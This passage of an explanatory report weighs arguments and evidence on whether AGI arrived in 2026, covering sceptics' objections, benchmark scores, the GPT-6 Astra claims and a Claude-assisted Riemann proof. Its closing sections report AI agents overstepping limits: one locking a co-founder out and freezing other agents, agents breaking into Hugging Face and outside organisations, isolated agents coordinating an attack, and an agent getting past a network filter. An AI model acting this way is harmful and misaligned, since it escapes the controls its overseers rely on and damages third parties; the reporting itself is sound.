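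He repeated the argument in June 2026, in Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, with larger numbers: 125 gigawatts, $8 to $12 trillion of spending, and close to $1 trillion of profit, which would take at best $4 trillion of extra revenue to produce. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and in September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Together that is about 3% of $4 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the data centres do not exist yet and other companies also sell AI. Still, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach $4 trillion, and these figures don't measure profit.

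IBM has a commercial interest in this argument, because it gains customers if companies conclude that the biggest models are overpriced. Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning it does not compete to build the largest general-purpose models. It sells software that helps companies run other developers' models, often smaller ones on their own machines. *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’* (Millward, 2026) puts IBM's AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in early 2026.

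The boom has also hurt IBM. Its shares fell 13% in one day in February 2026 after Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM mainframes (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*). In July they fell 25% after disappointing results. An analyst quoted in *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’* (Sataua, 2026) said customers were delaying mainframe purchases to spend on other hardware. Morgan said Krishna's view might be sour grapes, but that Krishna might also simply know the customers better. Krishna's interests matter more for the 0 to 1% estimate, which rests on his judgement alone, than for the cost argument, which anyone can check.

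The cost argument is also weak evidence about AGI because Krishna's pessimism about returns partly depends on his view that these data centres will not produce a machine that could do most paid work. Such a machine might well earn $4 trillion a year. The argument does matter for timing, because if investors lose patience, computing power will grow more slowly, and so may the time horizons that METR measured.

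### What the AAAI panel asked

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, suggests that many researchers shared Krishna's doubts. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in corporate research. The results appeared in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research by a panel led by Francesca Rossi of IBM.

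The panel did not ask for a date or a probability. "Unlikely" could mean a 30% chance to one person and 5% to another, so the result does not support a figure as low as Krishna's. It also did not ask whether researchers would soon find whatever was missing, so someone who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could consistently have answered "very unlikely".

The vaguest part of the question is "current approaches," which in 2024 might have meant only training larger models on more text or might also have included the reinforcement learning behind o1. Companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from later progress whether the majority was right about larger models and more text. The respondents were volunteers, and most academics cannot experiment on the largest models, though they have less money at stake than the laboratory leaders. The survey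 is good evidence that only a minority of researchers outside the leading companies believed in scaling alone, but much weaker evidence about what scaling can do.

### World models

Yann LeCun has been more specific about what is missing. He thinks that an intelligent machine needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the machine took some action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he described a design in which the machine chooses actions roughly like this:

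1. One network turns what the machine sees into a short summary, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.
2. Another network takes that summary and a possible action, and predicts the next summary.
3. The machine tries out many sequences of actions in this way and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.
4. It carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

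LeCun argues that text is too poor a source for learning such a model. By his estimate, a large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about as much data through the eyes alone.

The comparison shows that children get far more data than people usually assume, but it doesn't show that they need it. Much of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well. Many developers also train models on video.

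LeCun's second argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. This argument has held up poorly. An agent may produce 100,000 tokens during a long task, and to succeed half the time it could make no more than about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. Agents now complete such tasks, mostly because they notice and fix many of their mistakes, so those mistakes are not fatal.

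It is harder to tell whether LLMs have world models of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello had learned a model of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to correspond to a different position, the network usually proposed moves that were legal in the new one.

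*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, found the opposite for a more complicated world. They trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, and the best model gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. A model can predict well with an inaccurate map, at least until something changes. Both experiments used small models trained for one purpose, so they show what training on sequences can produce but don't establish what an LLM has learned.

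LeCun's alternative has had some success. In 2025, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*, a model of this kind trained on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could make an arm in an unfamiliar laboratory pick up an object and put it somewhere else in 65 to 80% of attempts. That is impressive after so little training on robots, but it is a long way from general intelligence. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop the idea, so he now has a financial stake in the objection.

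### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents lacked several things, including continual learning, so you cannot tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

A developer could keep training a model after its release, but new training tends to damage old knowledge. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) showed this with a small neural network that learned to add one to single digits and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first, because the same weights had to store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, but doing that separately for every user of a large model would be expensive.

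Developers mostly work around the problem. An agent can write notes to itself and read them at the start of the next job, or the model can take in a very long text at once. Dario Amodei argued in early 2026 that long inputs might make true continual learning unnecessary. A model that accepts a million tokens can hold about 750,000 words. If an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words in a working day, that is about seven and a half weeks of work. This is enough for many projects, but far less than the years of experience that make an employee valuable. Notes can cover a longer period if the agent writes down the right things and what it learned can be put into words.

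Karpathy's other complaint was about reinforcement learning, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, thousands of tokens of work yield at most one bit of information, and training also reinforces any wrong turns in a successful solution. He thought the method was terrible but better than what came before it. People, by contrast, review how they solved a problem and work out which parts went well, he said.

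He also expected reliability to take time. At Tesla, he said, getting from 90% to 99% took about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and his team gained two or three of these "nines" in about five years. Krishna told Millward that some financial work needs 99.9999% accuracy, five nines beyond 90%, which would take 8 to 13 years at Tesla's pace.

Software may improve faster than cars. On the curve that METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each doubling of the time horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks. A tenfold reduction therefore takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, reaching five nines (99.999% reliability) would take about five and a half years, though nobody has enough data to know whether the curve holds at such low failure rates.

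Karpathy's view of coding agents changed sooner than his forecast implied. In October he had found them little help in writing an unusual program from scratch. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. This is one programmer's experience, but he was a well-informed sceptic. It shows how quickly an accurate criticism of what AI can do can become outdated, although his point about continual learning has held up better.

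### How well models generalise

Ilya Sutskever's work on AlexNet and GPT-3 did much to start the age of scaling. In November 2025, when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, he told the same podcaster that this age was ending. He dated it from 2020 to 2025 and expected an age of research to follow, because making everything a hundred times larger would improve models without transforming them. He soon clarified that scaling would not stall, but that "something important will continue to be missing".

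Sutskever thought that models still lacked people's ability to generalise. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models were like the first, but with even more practice. This would explain why they could excel in difficult exams and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

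People may need fewer examples than models because evolution has already given them hundreds of millions of years of practice. Sutskever accepted this explanation for vision and movement. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for algebra or programming, and people still learn those from far fewer examples than a model needs. He concluded that human brains probably use a better learning method. This is a strong argument about efficiency, and close to Chollet's. It is weaker as an argument about what models will be able to do, because a company can afford to give a model a thousand lifetimes of practice and then run millions of copies.

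But practice cannot cover everything, so the important test is how well a model does on tasks unlike those it has practiced. Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against the view that LLMs cannot handle novelty. It does not refute Sutskever, since he was comparing how much experience people and models need. He expected a machine that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. Like Karpathy, he doubted the method much more than he doubted that the goal could be reached.

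### A claimed proof of impossibility

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but claim to have proved that training a system on data cannot produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in very favourable conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and draw as many examples as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program of limited length, which need only behave in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance.

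The proof connects this task to one that computer scientists already believe to be very hard. Suppose you have a supply of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. You know that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you have to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast method, you could give it these examples as if they were human behaviour and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and one that did not would point to the second.

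A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large class of others, known as NP, whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Almost all computer scientists think that no such methods exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. They argue that with inputs of realistic size, the task would need more resources than people could ever have.

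In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap in this argument. The examples in the hard problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, so the proof shows that no fast method works for every such pattern. Ingenia needs a method that works for only one of them, human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think it is one of the hard ones.

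The distinction matters in practice. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is also thought to be intractable in general, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that they would have to consider the biases of particular learning methods, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

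Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, because without the missing step the same reasoning would show that no network could learn to tell cats from dogs. LLMs also respond to ordinary questions as humans do far more often than chance, which is all that Ingenia had to achieve, though van Rooij and colleagues could answer that conversation is only part of human behaviour. These points remove a reason for thinking that learning from data cannot lead to AGI, but they don't prove that it will.

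### Scoring the gaps

The other objections name particular abilities that can be tested. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors, including Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, tried to test for them in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

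Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, for example, so psychologists group those tests under one ability. They chose ten broad abilities, divided each into narrower ones, and made each of the ten worth up to 10% of the total score.

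| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one session to the next. Karpathy described the same gap. Retrieval did not improve either, because both models could produce plenty of ideas from memory but also invented facts. The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, but the newer model reached 7% within two and a half years, so a zero on this scale does not mean an ability is out of reach.

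Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for some workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They say that developers use long inputs to make up for missing long-term storage, and searches of outside documents to make up for unreliable retrieval. Withholding credit is reasonable if the aim is to compare a model's abilities with a person's, but less reasonable if the aim is to predict what a system can do, since an employer might not care whether an agent remembers a client or looks her up.

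The equal weights are also a choice, and no experiment could show that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. The theory behind the list describes how abilities vary among people, and those abilities may group differently in machines. In people, a good vocabulary goes with other verbal skills partly because both reflect general ability and education. The tests also leave out physical skill and provide little evidence of whether a model can combine its abilities over weeks of work.

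Adding up the scores can also hide a complete lack of ability in one area behind strength in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the totals using averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees, and GPT-5's score fell from 57% to about 24%. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that a high total could mislead if one severe weakness held back the whole system.

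The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. A successor with full marks for everything except long-term storage would reach 90%. It would still not be AGI under this definition, even if good notes let it do most of the same work.

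## 2026: claims that AGI has arrived, tested against the evidence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI began (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both companies gain if investors and customers believe them.

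Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI made the claim as a company. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes it to OpenAI representatives. Musser attributes to OpenAI itself only the weaker claim that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Bauschard (2026) writes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman's answer to a reporter supports Bauschard. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when the reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

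Brockman's answer also confirms Willison's inference that the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract had gone, so no panel had to verify the claim.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Bauschard reads Brockman's remark about an era as a historical claim, comparing Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era without most of the features of later phones. On that reading, nobody can check the claim yet because it depends on what comes next. "We're there" is a claim about what exists now, so people can at least look for evidence against it.

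Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call the claim that Astra is AGI unproven, but it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that it isn't.

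### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. The system gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, see what changes, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. A player might discover, for example, that one button slides a block, that the block stops at walls, and that the level ends when the block reaches a marked square. Finishing in few actions matters because ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

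People can solve all the games in the benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The best AI model scored 0.5% at the time, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. On the day Astra was released, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another one.

The two results come from the same model. A game takes many separate requests, and Astra reasons at length before it answers each one. The standard harness is neutral between companies and does not use OpenAI's features for managing this reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. Without the adapter, Astra loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves and has to work out again how the game works from whatever record it still has.

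The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. There is a decent case for using 99.9% to judge what Astra can do, because people remember their own reasoning while they play and customers can buy the model with the same features. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. Prompt optimisation is a fair concern about the higher score, but it does much less to explain why Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on a neutral harness.

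ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It also warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI. According to Walsh, this is because the benchmark measures fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, and omits most other aspects of intelligence. A very low score would have been good evidence that Astra was not AGI, at least for anyone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence. A high score removes that objection but does not answer the others.

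### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the conferences that grew out of Goertzel's community, published its comparison of Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. The Society started from the position that no test is generally accepted.

The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, rather than direct results for Astra, for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design. It has become too easy to be useful, since nobody who trains a large neural network can trace exactly how it produced a particular poem.

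Several of the other proposals need a body or a long trial:

- In the coffee test, which comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters a strange house and makes coffee.
- In the Robot Student Test, it enrols at a university and earns a degree.
- In Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, it does the jobs that people are paid to do.

Astra's published scores include no results for any of these tests. Astra is software, so it would need a robot to attempt the coffee test. Nilsson's test is the closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and would be the most informative, but it would also take the most work, because someone would have to try the system in a large sample of occupations.

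The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus referred to the list in his reply to Huang. The marks below are an interpretation of the public evidence on Astra and do not settle the bet.

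| Task | Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately | Untested | |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Untested | |
| Write engaging short biographies without invented facts | Untested | |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Untested | |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Passed in part | ARC-AGI-3, whose games are far simpler than commercial ones |
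| Turn any written proof into a form that a computer can check | Passed in part | Astra formalised a long proof by another OpenAI model |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not passed | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of a standard test of work at the command line |
| Write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality, almost unaided | Not passed | No known example |
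| Write a screenplay of Oscar quality, almost unaided | Not passed | No known example |
| Make a discovery of Nobel Prize quality, almost unaided | Not passed | The best candidates came from other models |

If Astra passed all four untested tasks and judges accepted both partial passes, it would have six passes and still need two of the last four. It does not look close to passing the Pulitzer task. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* in late November that AI systems remained remarkably bad at writing, although a journalist he quotes found Astra clearly the best of them.

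Most people would also fail this test. Very few can write a prize-winning book, and hardly any of them could also formalise proofs. The list is therefore closer to Morris and colleagues' "Exceptional" level than to their "Competent" one, and a system could complete fewer than eight of the tasks and still match an ordinary adult at most cognitive work. The four untested tasks, which could be tried in a few weeks, are more revealing because they come closest to what an ordinary educated person can do.

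The discovery in the last row is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI disclosed it within days of Astra's release. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the solution, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the work of several systems. That is a valid criticism of Huang, who named Astra, but it matters less for the general question of whether AGI has arrived, since a company could offer several models through one interface and customers would neither know nor care which one had answered.

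### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and the limit on the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number, however far you count. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that the zeta function equals zero only at some known "trivial" points and at points on a single line. Mathematicians have assumed it is true in thousands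 of published results.

Alpöge says the argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov needed an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a repeated zero as often as it repeats. If every solution is a zero of such a polynomial repeated at least ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. You show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so for more than fifty years nobody could extend the method to the primes.

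The new proof replaces repetition with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. The note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that ideas from a simplified case "led us to examine chaining theta lifts" and that Claude suggested the length. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, while Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reads the note as crediting Claude with both. Alpöge says that he chose the setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

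So the machine did not work alone. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a very skilful jockey on a really fast horse, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* But the machine apparently supplied some of the direction too. Goertzel had told Musser in September that Astra lacked a creative spark. Whether or not the √*X* step counts as creative, Alpöge, who is well placed to judge whether it was routine, found it astounding.

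#### What the checkers certified

Alpöge posted about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. Lean is a programming language for stating mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

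The two remaining risks are that the kernel could have a bug and that the code could prove something that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers worked on both within a day. Several kernels written independently by different people accepted the proof, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Two comparison tools showed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

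Mint (2026) reported that on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Maier notes that a few long checks were still running the next morning, but none had rejected the proof. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis. Sutherland's checks support that claim only for the Dirichlet L-functions, not for the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include under the same name.

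Outsiders have checked few, if any, other claims about AI as thoroughly or as quickly as this one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The delay is about credit and procedure and is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

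#### A proof that nobody can explain

Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument when he released it. He took his account of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and wrote in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alpöge said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so it is best not to rely on the figure.

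By December no journal had published a complete account for human readers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written an explanatory draft, and Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*. At one line a second, a person could read the shorter version in about 21 hours, though understanding it would take far longer. The cut suggests that most of the original was padding or repetition, as Alpöge had guessed.

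The missing explanation is a serious loss for mathematicians, who value a proof largely for the ideas they can reuse. It matters much less for judging ability, since we don't usually deny that someone solved a problem because others have trouble following the solution.

The proof's value as evidence of AGI depends on whether the same ability carries over to other work. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and few people had expected this one to be proved so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in about 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, so the result was not a complete surprise. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had never expected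 to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime, called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Formal mathematics is also close to ideal for reinforcement learning, because a checker can give a definite verdict on every step. Understanding AI suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including AI research. Both could be right, since there is no checker for wedding plans but there is one for much of the work of making a model faster or cheaper.

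A mathematician working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost twelve years on a draft of more than 900 pages, which became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it credible, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit. If the proof holds up, the problem was within reach of one very persistent person, and the more striking thing about Alpöge and Claude's work is its speed. The timeline in the note runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

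### Superintelligence and the driving test

Elon Musk went further than Brockman or Huang. On 22 November, replying to a post about the proof, he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence in the post.

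Yann LeCun replied sarcastically that we have superintelligence but still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. Most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, he wrote, while carmakers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and implied that robots fall short of cats too.

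Musk's inference fails on the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, which covers nearly all cognitive tasks. The proof was one task in one subject, and an expert chose the direction. People made the same kind of inference from chess in the 1960s, although a model that can also discuss law and write software is a much better candidate than Deep Blue was.

LeCun's reply is effective against Musk, because driving needs little strength or dexterity, and a machine that was better than people at nearly everything cognitive ought to be able to learn it. But the reply proves less than it seems to, since nobody has shown that the Claude model behind the proof would fail at driving if it had a car and enough time. Self-driving cars run other networks, on computers small enough to fit in the car and fast enough to react in a fraction of a second, so their limits are only indirect evidence about the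 Claude model.

In replies to LeCun that NDTV (2026) collected, some people said that driverless cars already carry paying customers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. Both points are true, although Waymo's cars fall short of level 5, a standard that most human drivers would not meet in a blizzard either. Counting those 17 years narrows the gap in experience but leaves it very large, because 17 years is about 150,000 hours, including sleep, and billions of hours is at least ten thousand times that.

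LeCun's point about practice is therefore a strong argument about how efficiently machines learn, and under Chollet's approach it counts against the claim that AGI has arrived. LeCun's point about robots counts against that claim only if the definition of AGI includes physical skill. OpenAI's charter includes it when read literally, but Levels of AGI does not.

### How often agents still need help

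Astra's results are weaker on ordinary office work than on mathematics. Brockman singled out its control of a computer, saying it could "zip through spreadsheets" and fill out forms at superhuman speed. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation. An assistant that failed more than half of its office tasks would be too unreliable, however fast it worked. The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

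These percentages are not on a common scale, because test designers choose how hard to make each benchmark, and nobody publishes a new one that existing models already pass. The 56-point gap between Astra's scores therefore doesn't measure how much better it is at mathematics than at office work. Still, most office workers could do the routine office tasks and almost nobody could do the mathematics, so the order of difficulty for Astra is roughly the reverse of the order for people. Under a definition of AGI that requires human performance across the whole range of tasks, a system's weakest area determines whether it qualifies.

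OpenAI's experience with its own agents supports the same conclusion. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Yet Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all tasks. If 80% of the tasks succeeded, for example, agents completed fewer than 40% without help.

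METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for a model released months earlier. The two figures may not measure hours in the same way, but the difference is in the expected direction, since real research is messier than METR's tasks. The need for help also matters under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

Open-ended research is harder still, because someone has to judge whether the result was worth having. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended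 in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew how they had answered their own questions, which may have made them harsher judges. The models also predate Astra. Still, the study examines something that benchmarks tend to miss. The agents could carry out a plan, but experts objected to the resulting research. Alpöge's proof needed no such judgement, because the question was 167 years old and everyone already agreed that it mattered.

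Newer models have not settled the matter. By the end of November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi judged in *AI #197* to be more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. Sy Campos, a user he quotes, said an agent running on the model took over all of his start-up's agents, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. The trouble apparently started when a question about an old security flaw set off a content filter and stopped the lead agent. One company's story is weak evidence, but a business that depends on agents has to plan for such failures as well as for wrong answers.

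### Why the pauses of 2026 were not an AI winter

Much larger failures of control led the laboratories to stop some of their own work. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

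Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

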